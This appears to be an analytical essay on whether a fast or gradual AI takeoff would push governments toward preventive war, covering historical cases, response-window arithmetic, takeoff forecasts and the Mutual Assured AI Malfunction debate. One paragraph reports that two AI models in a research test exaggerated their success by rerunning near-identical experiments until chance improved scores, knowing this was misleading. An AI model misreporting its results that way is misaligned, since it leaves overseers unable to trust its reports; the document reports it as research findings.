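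In a 2009 version of their paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps say their findings challenge the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks. Some individual cases are hard to reconcile with this. Indian officials worried about condemnation, and American officials worried about the military costs of attacking China and North Korea. The discrepancy may arise partly because a government can seriously consider a strike, and so be counted in the data, before such costs persuade it to stop.

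### What the record says about speed

Few studies have tested the effect of speed directly. *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg 2009), an MIT master's thesis, covers nearly every pair of states in every year from 1821 to 2001, more than 570,000 observations. It measures a state's power as its share of the world's population, urban population, industry, energy, soldiers and military spending, and the speed of a shift as the average yearly change in the power gap between two states over the previous five years. The outcome studied is the start of a war or of any lesser use of force, which happened in 0.11 percent of observations.

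In one of Fogg's main tests, the yearly risk of conflict was about 6 percentage points higher for the fastest shifts in the data, which are very rare, than for pairs of states whose balance did not change. A more typical difference in speed, one standard deviation, would add about 0.2 points, which is still large next to a base rate of 0.11 percent.

But the result depends on how Fogg measures the shift. When Fogg measures it in proportion to the two states' own power, faster shifts are associated with slightly less conflict, and the effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The proportional measure seems closer to the theory, since a few hundred extra tanks matter much more between two small states than between two superpowers. Fogg also measures changes that have already happened, whereas governments fight preventive wars over changes they expect. Some of the fast shifts may also result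 from an approaching war, because a state that fears attack will arm.

An earlier study by Alsharabati (1997), which Fogg cites, found the opposite. It concluded that slow shifts were more dangerous because the two states stayed close to equal for longer, which left more time for a dispute to start a war. Both findings could be right. Suppose a fast shift carries a 4 percent risk of war each year for two years, and a slow one carries a 1 percent risk each year for twenty. The fast shift is four times as dangerous each year, but its total risk is about 8 percent, compared with 18 percent for the slow one.

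A laboratory experiment can vary the size of a power shift while holding constant the other things that differ between real countries. In *Preventive Wars* (2022), Abbink, Dong and Huang had participants play a rising and a declining power that bargained in two rounds. Between the rounds, the rising side's chance of winning a war increased. Declining players started fewer wars when the increase was smaller, as the bargaining models predict for a shift that comes in one step. However, players in a laboratory risk very little compared with governments.

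In the four historical cases, the time left to act and the expected change in power were often quite different:

| Case | Time left to act, as leaders saw it | Expected change in power | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Two or three years | Large, within that time | Risked a general war |
| Japan, 1941 | Months | Very large, within three years | Attacked |
| United States, 1964 | Months, until the first test | Small for many years | Held back |
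| Israel, 1981 | Weeks or months, until the reactor started | Very large, but years away | Bombed the reactor |

A close deadline alone did not produce action. The United States and Israel each had only weeks or months before a visible event, but Israel acted and the United States did not. Israel expected a threat to its existence, while American officials expected a weak rival to become slightly stronger. The comparison supports Levy's view that the size of an expected decline matters as well as its speed. The risks of acting also differed, since attacking China could have led to a major war.

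Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and all involved slower change than the fastest AI takeoffs forecasters describe. The economic shifts in Lee's sample took between eight and 54 years, and Germany and Japan expected the military balance to turn within about three years. A takeoff that changed the balance between major powers in a few months would have no close precedent among these cases.

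The record is clearer about how haste affects decisions once a crisis has begun. For the first three days of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, most of Kennedy's advisers favored an air attack on the Soviet missiles. They developed the idea of a naval quarantine on the fourth day, and they did not recognize until October 26 that a pledge not to invade Cuba could help settle the crisis, as it later did. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that a decision on the first day might have been quite different and much riskier. If the advisers had believed they had only three days to act, they would probably have recommended the air attack.

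## Fast takeoff: warning time against time to decisive advantage

President Kennedy's advisers had the four days they needed to come up with the quarantine of Cuba. A government watching a rival's AI takeoff would also need time to think, and whether it had enough would depend on when the warning came and how long a response took.

### The response window as a subtraction

Warning time runs from the first credible evidence of a dangerous advance to the point at which the rival's advantage is decisive. A government uses up part of it agreeing on what is happening. Deciding what to do takes more, and so does carrying out the decision. Then the action needs time to have an effect. Whatever remains is the response window:

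response window = warning time − (time to agree + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect)

Suppose a government gets six months' warning. It needs two months to agree on the facts and one month for each of the three other steps, or five months in total. Its response window is one month, so it can start up to a month late and still succeed. With only four months' warning, the window is minus one month, and the government will be too late even if it starts at once.

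Arms control experts have long reasoned this way. Gan cites an American assessment of how to verify START, the US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan applies the same reasoning to a pause in AI development. If the follower secretly breaks the pause, the leader must detect this and restart its own program in less time than the follower needs to catch up.

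Agreeing on what is happening may take longest. In 2026, staff at the AI evaluation organization METR spent several months investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with unusual access to the company, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. They estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence from the published version. A foreign government would have to rely on that version and its own spies.

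Companies also decide how much of their progress outsiders see. When OpenAI published data on its models' progress in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If OpenAI had kept the data private, a rival's warning time might have started later.

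Governments can take weeks to make a decision even when they have prepared for it. In 1964, President Johnson's advisers learned that China's nuclear test site could soon be ready, and they took two to seven weeks to decide to let the test go ahead, although the government had been considering the question for more than a year. The time an action needs to take effect varies even more. A ban on chip exports does little to slow a rival until its existing chips become inadequate, whereas damage to a data center slows the rival immediately.

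A government can respond faster by choosing and preparing its measures beforehand, but it would still have to establish that the feared advance was happening.

### Why a capability alarm comes late

Suppose a government decides to act when its rival is halfway through the takeoff, and the rival's advantage becomes decisive at the end. On Gan's 18-month path, the rival reaches the halfway point only after 15 months, which leaves the government about three months. If its response takes five months, it will finish about two months too late.

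Gan also ran the model with a 36-month takeoff. His equations give these times for both:

| Share of takeoff completed | 18-month takeoff: month reached | Months left | 36-month takeoff: month reached | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 | 12.0 | 16.5 | 19.5 |
| 25% | 11.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 15.1 | 2.9 | 31.9 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 1.0 | 34.6 | 1.4 |

Lengthening the takeoff from 18 to 36 months gives a government that waits for the halfway mark only about five more weeks to act, because almost 17 of the 18 extra months come before that mark. If computing power keeps doubling every six months, the second half in this model always lasts less than five months, however long the whole takeoff is. If computing power doubled only once a year, the second half of a 36-month takeoff would last almost six months.

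The alarm comes late because the rival covers the remaining distance much faster than it covered the first part. When the rival has covered half the distance in the 18-month takeoff, research is moving about 7.6 times as fast as at the start. Better AI has made each unit of computing power 3.2 times as productive, and growth in computing power has multiplied the pace by another 2.4. Both factors keep rising, so an official who measured the current pace perfectly but assumed it would stay constant would expect the second half to take 5.4 months, almost twice the actual time.

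To leave five months for a response, the warning would have to come when the rival was 35 percent of the way through the shorter takeoff or 45 percent of the way through the longer one. A response that took a year, perhaps because it required an international coalition, would have to begin at 10 or 21 percent, respectively, when the rival's AI would still look only modestly better than at the start.

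These percentages come from an artificial index that no government can measure. If officials underestimated the rival by ten points, an alarm set for 50 percent would sound when the rival was actually at 60, leaving two months instead of three. Measurement may also get worse as the danger grows. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

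The rival's advantage may also become decisive before or after the takeoff ends. If it became decisive 75 percent of the way through, a government warned at the halfway point would have less than two months to act. If the rival needed another six months after the takeoff ended to turn its AI's inventions into working weapons, the same government would have almost nine months. In Gan's model, a six-month production delay therefore adds far more time for this government than doubling the length of the takeoff does.

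An alarm based on the pace of progress would sound earlier than one based on the level of capability. The pace doubles by about month 7 on the 18-month path, leaving 11 months, and by about month 10 on the 36-month path, leaving 26 months. But a temporary burst of progress can look the same as the beginning of a takeoff.

Anthropic has adopted an alarm of this kind for its own development. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, the company wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the confidential evidence, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A rival government deciding whether to risk a conflict could easily spend months on the same disagreement.

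### How fast a takeoff might be

Gan's 18 and 36 months are illustrations. Gan reports that published forecasts from the AI Futures Model for the same stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months. Their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so the forecasters all see at least a 10 percent chance that the takeoff will take more than 3.6 years.

One of the most detailed estimates is *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which the research organization Forethought simulates what would happen after AI had fully automated AI research. The simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The supply of chips stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software, which includes algorithms, data and training methods.

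The outcome depends mainly on three uncertain factors. The first is how much software research speeds up at the start, for which Forethought used a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The second is whether each improvement speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more. Forethought thought it about 60 percent likely that progress would keep accelerating, at least initially. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which Forethought said takes a lot of guesswork to estimate.

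Forethought estimated these chances of compressing AI progress, measured in years at its recent pace:

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years' worth of AI progress could plausibly happen within one year. Forethought assumes that software has supplied about half of recent progress, so software alone would need six years at its old pace to match three years of overall progress. At eight times that pace, it would need nine months. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and ChatGPT.

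The estimate is conservative in that it leaves out new chips, but it also assumes that nobody slows the work for safety checks. Forethought has little confidence in the exact figures. For a government that needs five months to respond, the 40 percent chance of that much progress in four months matters more than the 60 percent chance of it in a year.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would choose such an AI over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Gan's takeoff ends at this second milestone. If both milestones fell in 2027, less than a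 year would separate them.

METR's report on Anthropic did the most to change their minds. They calculated from it that progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without help from AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4 percent in even their most aggressive model.

Other evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is further trained to reason or follow instructions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

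This may not mean that AI is speeding up its own development. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had released two years of delayed human research at once and then applied computing power it had not yet used for pretraining. A company can use such a backlog only once. Loss also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. These gains can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

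The speedup at Anthropic may have a similar explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments begun that year, observed that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's did the same about a year later. If Anthropic just adopted the same technique later, each company's progress sped up once, with no sign of compounding acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that the acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

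The most direct evidence against an imminent takeoff comes from a test of whether AI can invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on AI chips to devise a technique that would match a recent human invention they had not seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

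Both models exaggerated their success. They reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their own records show that they knew this was misleading. Newer models still did not match the human method, though they had probably read about it during training. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, though they also called recent progress exceptionally fast. The test was narrow because it had only one invention to match, but broader evidence points the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ...*, found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

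METR's results and these tests can both be right, because AI could double a laboratory's pace by writing code and running experiments while people still choose the ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded from METR's findings that full automation was much closer than he had thought, but he became only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterward. He argued that a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but that a shortage could still appear later. The evidence that a takeoff will start soon is therefore stronger than the evidence that it would be over in months.

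### The argument from speed to pressure

The argument that a fast takeoff creates pressure to act starts with a government believing that its rival's AI will give the rival a decisive advantage. A fast takeoff makes this belief more plausible because a lead of a few months can become a large gap in capability. But Patell and Guest point out that a state with a secure nuclear arsenal would be hard to dominate.

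The government must also believe that it cannot protect itself by negotiating. Fearon's model supports this premise when power shifts quickly. Acting must harm the government less than giving in would. This condition probably rules out war between nuclear powers, but not sabotage or economic pressure.

Finally, the government must still have time to act. Bargaining models usually assume this, because they let the declining state see the shift coming and fight before it happens. A very fast takeoff makes the assumption doubtful, because the speed that increases the motive to stop a rival also shortens the time available to do it.

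The main objection to the claim that a faster takeoff always means more pressure is that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. If a preventive response takes five months and clear evidence arrives three months before the leader has a decisive advantage, a government gains nothing by planning to wait for that evidence. A rational government in that position can either act on a forecast before the takeoff begins or decide not to act.

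### Acting on a forecast or not acting

The better choice depends on five quantities. Let p be the probability that the rival will gain a decisive advantage and use it against the state, L the loss the state would then suffer, and K the burden of acting. Early action prevents the loss with probability e. Late action prevents it with probability w, which takes into account that a later chance may not remain.

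Early action is worth peL − K. A government that waits pays for action only if the danger proves real, so waiting is worth p(wL − K), or nothing if late action would not be worth its cost. Early action is better when

peL − K > p × max(wL − K, 0)

Suppose domination would cost the state 100, action costs 20, and early action works half the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a later chance affects the probability at which early action becomes worthwhile:

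| Chance that late action would work | Probability of danger needed to justify early action |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Never justified |
| 40% | 67% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 20% or less | 40% |

If late action would work as often as early action, waiting is at least as good, because the government avoids acting when the danger turns out not to be real. As takeoff gets faster, late action becomes less likely to work, so the case for acting on a forecast gets stronger. But once late action is no longer worth attempting, a still faster takeoff doesn't strengthen that case further. In this example, a government that puts the probability of danger at 30 percent would not act, however fast it expected the takeoff to be.

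Forty percent is a demanding standard. Suppose the government puts the chance of AI surpassing top experts before 2028 at 50 percent, the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues give. To reach 40 percent, it would still have to be 80 percent sure that its rival would have this AI, that the AI would confer a decisive advantage, and that the rival would use the advantage against it. If these three were independent, being 90 percent sure of each would make the government only 73 percent sure of all three.

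The loss caused by acting matters just as much. If early action caused a loss of 5 instead of 20, it would be worthwhile at a 10 percent chance of danger, provided there was no later opportunity to act. If it caused a loss above 50, it would not be worthwhile even if the danger were certain. Forecasts can therefore justify measures that do little harm or can be reversed long before they could justify a war.

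An agreement is one way to act early without force. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project proposed a deal in which the United States and China would verify each other's restraint and prevent a runaway takeoff. His team puts the chance of a deal like this at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo wants more time mainly because he doubts a few months would be enough to make superhuman AI safe, but the deal would also reduce each country's reason to attack the other.

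Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor because it forecast an Iraqi nuclear weapon, whereas the United States foresaw a Chinese nuclear arsenal and accepted it.

Forecasts of AI are less stable than forecasts of when a reactor will be completed. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. The sharp revision came in November, when the group's different methods still gave dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028, a spread almost as long as Gan's 18-month takeoff.

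This instability gives a government a reason to wait for a better forecast, since the next revision might remove the case for acting. Waiting is also risky, because a revision can show that the government has a year less than it expected. If a government had planned around the August forecast, the time it lost in November could have been longer than most of the response windows calculated above.

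Leaders who learned of a takeoff too late might act anyway, as Japan's leaders chose war in 1941 without good odds. They could also misjudge how late it was. A five-month response begun at the halfway mark of Gan's 18-month takeoff would finish about two months after the rival's advantage had become decisive. But officials who assumed that the current pace would continue would expect to have 5.4 months left and conclude that the response could just succeed.

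## Gradual progress and the missing trigger

A government watching a rival's AI improve gradually could have years to respond and still see no clear moment to act. Each month's progress would look much like the last month's, so waiting one more month would always seem reasonable. A gradual shift in power might therefore pass without a crisis, even though the same shift would cause one if it came all at once.

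### Steps too small to fight over

In Powell's bargaining model, if a rising state's chance of winning a war is going to climb by 30 percentage points in a single jump, patient states go to war only if fighting would destroy less than about 23 percent of what they are fighting over. If the climb instead comes in 30 steps of one point each, a government that judged each step on its own would go to war only if fighting would destroy less than 1 percent. Hardly any war destroys so little, so the government would accept each step and, after 30 of them, would have accepted the whole climb.

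The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point about land in *The Art of Commitment*. He wrote that many territories are not worth fighting over, particularly if the fighting might get out of control. The same may be true of one month's progress in AI.

A government that looks further ahead has no reason to treat the steps separately. The speed condition derived from Fearon's model depends on how much power shifts in a year, not on the number of steps. With the numbers used earlier, fighting is better than waiting if the rising state gains more than 4.5 points a year, or about 0.09 points a week. A 30-point climb spread evenly over one year adds 0.58 points a week, more than six times that limit, so the declining state has reason to fight in the first week. Spread over ten years, the climb adds 0.06 points a week and peace holds. Small steps therefore prevent war in this model only if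 they also slow the shift.

Even leaders who look ahead may wait for better evidence. In the one-year climb, the declining state loses about 0.58 percent of the stake by waiting a week. Suppose that avoiding a needless war would save it half the stake, and that each week brings a 2 percent chance of learning that the rival will not gain after all. The expected benefit of waiting a week is then about 1 percent of the stake, which exceeds the loss. The chance of good news should shrink as weeks pass without any, so a consistent government would eventually stop waiting, but it would have to choose the day from its own calculations because no outside event would mark it.

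### No natural line

A government could try to solve this problem by announcing a red line, a level of AI capability that it would not tolerate. Its officials, its allies and its rival would all have to recognize the same line.

Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* explains why some lines are easier to agree on than others. People who cannot communicate can still coordinate on an option that stands out, now called a focal point. When Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York with no prior arrangement, many chose Grand Central Station at noon. He thought limits in war worked the same way. Two enemies can both recognize a rule against using any poison gas, but if the rule allowed a little, they could argue about how much.

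China's first nuclear test was a clear line, because a device either explodes or does not. An AI that does 60 percent of a laboratory's research is not obviously different from one that does 55 percent. If a government wanted its allies to help enforce a limit, it would have to get them all to agree on the same percentage, and any ally that wanted to avoid a confrontation would have reason to argue for a higher one.

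A rival can also erode a line gradually. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study by the political scientist Richard Maass, traces the term to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have cut away his opponents' party like slices of salami. Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War, in which either superpower could begin an intrusion "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then gradually enlarge it. One of his examples, quoted in Athenarium's summary of his work, is a child who has been told not to go in the water and sits on the bank with his feet in it.

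The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* describe a hypothetical Soviet takeover of West Berlin in small steps. After some border clashes, the Soviet Union sends a division to keep things calm. Then it cuts the corridor to the city, and East Germany offers to supply the people trapped there. Moscow has an innocent explanation for each step, so Western leaders are not sure it is an invasion until the Red Army already holds Berlin.

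Maass's main cases are American policy toward Spanish Florida between 1809 and 1819 and Russia's actions against Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, according to Inkstick's *Beneath the State, Part II*. He also cites China's bases in the Spratly Islands, which another state could now undo only by acting more aggressively. In all these cases a government chose to move in small steps, but AI progress may come in small steps without anyone intending it, so a leader with no hostile plan could still cross its rival's limit.

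A leader could also do this deliberately. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney suggests that the United States might expand its computing capacity and training runs so slowly that China never sees a clear break.

### Civilian and military progress together

Even a small step can alarm a rival if it is openly military, while economic growth alone may not, as with Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. With AI, a government may be unable to tell military growth from economic growth.

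Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe develop this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organization RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas civilian and military AI are deeply intertwined and often work identically. To confirm that a rival's AI was purely civilian, inspectors would need access to that rival's military and economic secrets.

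In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, adds that AI capabilities tend to advance together. A model that programs better than any before it will probably be better at AI research too, even if its developer never aimed for that. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, a skill useful to both defenders and attackers.

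A government that sabotaged such a model would be attacking a commercial product, and might also have misunderstood what it saw. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives an example in which American officials notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

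Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. This would make both restraint easier to verify and a hostile step easier to see, which could supply the trigger that is now missing.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers, which Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), depends on states recognizing when a rival has gone too far. A state that made an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Their responses would escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and, in the extreme, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists by default and want states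 to make it more stable.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. MAIM instead relies on threatening to disable a project before it succeeds. Its supporters often call this preemption, but it is preventive action.

A "destabilizing" AI project would set off the sabotage, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not define that term precisely. They write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. Their clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. A recursion might give one state a monopoly on power if it succeeded, or leave nobody in control of the AI if it failed. They acknowledge that defining the thresholds for escalation is a "wicked" problem, an open-ended one with no purely technical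 solution.

### The dispute over the red line

Three RAND researchers criticized the proposal that same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They warned that it would be very hard to know when a rival's AI had reached the critical moment of danger. Each side would therefore scrutinize the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could result in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr quotes these warnings in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, and adds that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war.

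Abecassis tests MAIM against conditions taken from deterrence theory. A rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line, and the state that draws the line must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. He thinks a recursion is a poor red line because it comes so late that very little may separate acceptable automation from a decisive advantage. AI's help to researchers also grows smoothly, so no single model marks the change from assisting them to replacing them.

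METR's investigation of Anthropic supports his point about monitoring, since METR had unusual access to the company and the size of the speedup was still very uncertain. A laboratory could also keep a few people to approve experiments and claim that its research was only AI-assisted.

Drawing the line earlier creates other problems. Developers can improve a model considerably after its main training, so a model that tested below the line might later cross it. MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat depends on a state being able to monitor the line, and it would need inspections to do that.

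He would prefer lines based on chip manufacturing or on the concentration of computing power in data centers. Any particular number of chips would be as arbitrary as a level of capability, but inspectors can count chips. However, such a limit would hold back advanced AI altogether, including its benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend recursion as a red line because in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that require "reasonable"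 behavior without defining it. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" would be too empty a threshold to deter anyone. They argue that if all other communication fails, early acts of escalation can show a rival that it has crossed a line.

Nobody knows how large a blackout would bring a nuclear response. The power grid is still an imperfect comparison, because everyone would notice a blackout, whereas full automation of research might have no outward sign. Wildeford draws a similar contrast in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* between MAIM and nuclear deterrence, which has a clear and visible red line.

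Sabotage is also hard to use as a message. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter a state even if that state cannot tell who would be responsible for the sabotage. But a laboratory whose training run fails for no apparent reason learns neither who objected nor what to stop doing. To show what it will not tolerate, the saboteur would have to reveal its role, which would make retaliation more likely.

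Delaney considers the lack of clear red lines a reason, though not a decisive one, to doubt that China would act. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks it 60 percent likely to take action that set American AI back by at least six months. He then gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down, which makes the chance of all three about 25 percent. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show that someone can accept the criticism of the red line and still consider sabotage likely.

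### Whether AGI could serve as the line

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any level of general capability could be a useful threshold. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from May 2025, they ask why, if AGI is so momentous, it would not be obvious when someone had built it. They write that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would be "not an actionable event". In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they argue that AGI would not shock the economy because new technology takes decades to spread through it.

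The argument is weaker for military power. A government could put a very capable AI to work on weapons or cyberattacks long before most businesses had reorganized around it. Other thresholds might matter more than AGI for this purpose. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, wrote in 2026 that it was time to move on from the term "AGI". She recommends naming the specific milestone that is supposed to change everything, such as fully automated AI research, which is also the milestone Hendrycks and colleagues chose. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also allow that a capability other than AGI might confer a decisive strategic advantage.

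Delaney argues that even superintelligence has no sharp threshold, since a country that reached it a week before its rival would not automatically dominate. Dominance would depend on the gap between the two countries' capabilities. If so, a government would have to track both programs as they advanced and decide when the gap had become intolerable, which is harder than watching for one event.

Mazarr expects this gradual progress to calm governments. He thinks superintelligence will emerge unevenly across fields, from "a thousand incremental steps", and that many of its advantages will take years to have practical effects. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest Chinese experts see no approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage.

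His view is consistent with the warning he helped write about a hair-trigger balance, because that warning was about states that had committed themselves to attacking at a threshold they couldn't locate. States without such a policy would have less reason to search for the threshold or to fear that a rival was about to attack over it.

### The ambiguous period and the race

Contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a long, unclear approach to AGI is safer than a quick one. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when states are unsure of their rivals' capabilities, intentions and limits. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster approach would shorten the pre-AGI period, and AGI might then help governments avoid misunderstandings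 by foreseeing how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the danger comes from the race itself. He argues that companies competing to be first already cut corners on safety, and that some now give outside testers only days or weeks with models they might once have held back for months. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons could feel compelled to strike first, even on incomplete information. The Cold War powers had years to develop stable deterrence, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

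Kreps's case depends on openness as well as speed, because she assumes that governments can observe test results, computing power and other signs of progress. Racing states have reason to hide these, and a fast, secret race would combine the dangers that worry both authors. The volume's editors note that competition might make openness less likely even after AGI arrives.

Kreps is right that a long period of moderate danger can carry more total risk than a short period of greater danger, but her argument for speed matters less if the dangerous period will be short anyway. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are much closer to Brundage's. If they are right, racing would remove little uncertainty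 and leave even less time for safety.

Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same volume that stability depends less on the real pace of AI than on what leaders believe about it. Their beliefs can change much more suddenly than the technology.

### Sudden alarm from gradual progress

Gradual progress can look abrupt to governments because they do not watch it continuously. On Gan's 18-month path, a government that reviewed its rival's progress every three months would find the takeoff 29 percent complete at month 12, 49 percent complete at month 15, and finished at month 18. More than half of the takeoff would happen between the last two reviews.

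Public opinion can lag in the same way. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that approached the best American ones at reasoning and, according to AI Frontiers, cost much less to develop. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they had been surprised. Yet a month before R1's release, DeepSeek had published the model it was based on, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that that model's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend.

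Governments responded quickly, mostly with administrative and economic measures. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Italy blocked the DeepSeek app over data protection, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices. Leaders of a congressional committee urged tighter controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In April the American government began requiring licenses to export the H20, but in July it told Nvidia that it would grant them.

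The H20 restriction was preventive action under the broad definition used in the AI debate, though it was mild and reversible. It extended chip controls that dated from 2022. DeepSeek's release strengthened the case for extending those controls, but did not push the United States into a new kind of conflict.

In 2026, METR's report on Anthropic had a similar effect on forecasters. The speedup it described had presumably built up over months, but the evidence came in a single document, and the AI Futures Project sharply revised its forecasts. A foreign government that drew the same conclusion would have had little reason to announce it.

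An event can also frighten the public and its leaders without showing that one state is about to dominate another. Mazarr expects a series of "threat moments", such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI causing harm on its own. He notes that some observers saw Moltbook, an online network for AI agents that attracted attention in early 2026, as a warning of serious risks.

### Peace, drift or an arbitrary moment

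Britain's decline relative to the United States before 1914 shows that a gradual shift in power can end peacefully. No single year of American growth gave Britain a reason to fight, and Britain used the time to settle its main disputes with the United States. Another state could let each step pass without settling anything, until it is too weak to resist. For most of the shift, the two states would look the same from outside. Their outcomes are more likely to differ when the shift is fast, because a takeoff lasting a year or two leaves little time to negotiate terms that would keep the weaker state secure.

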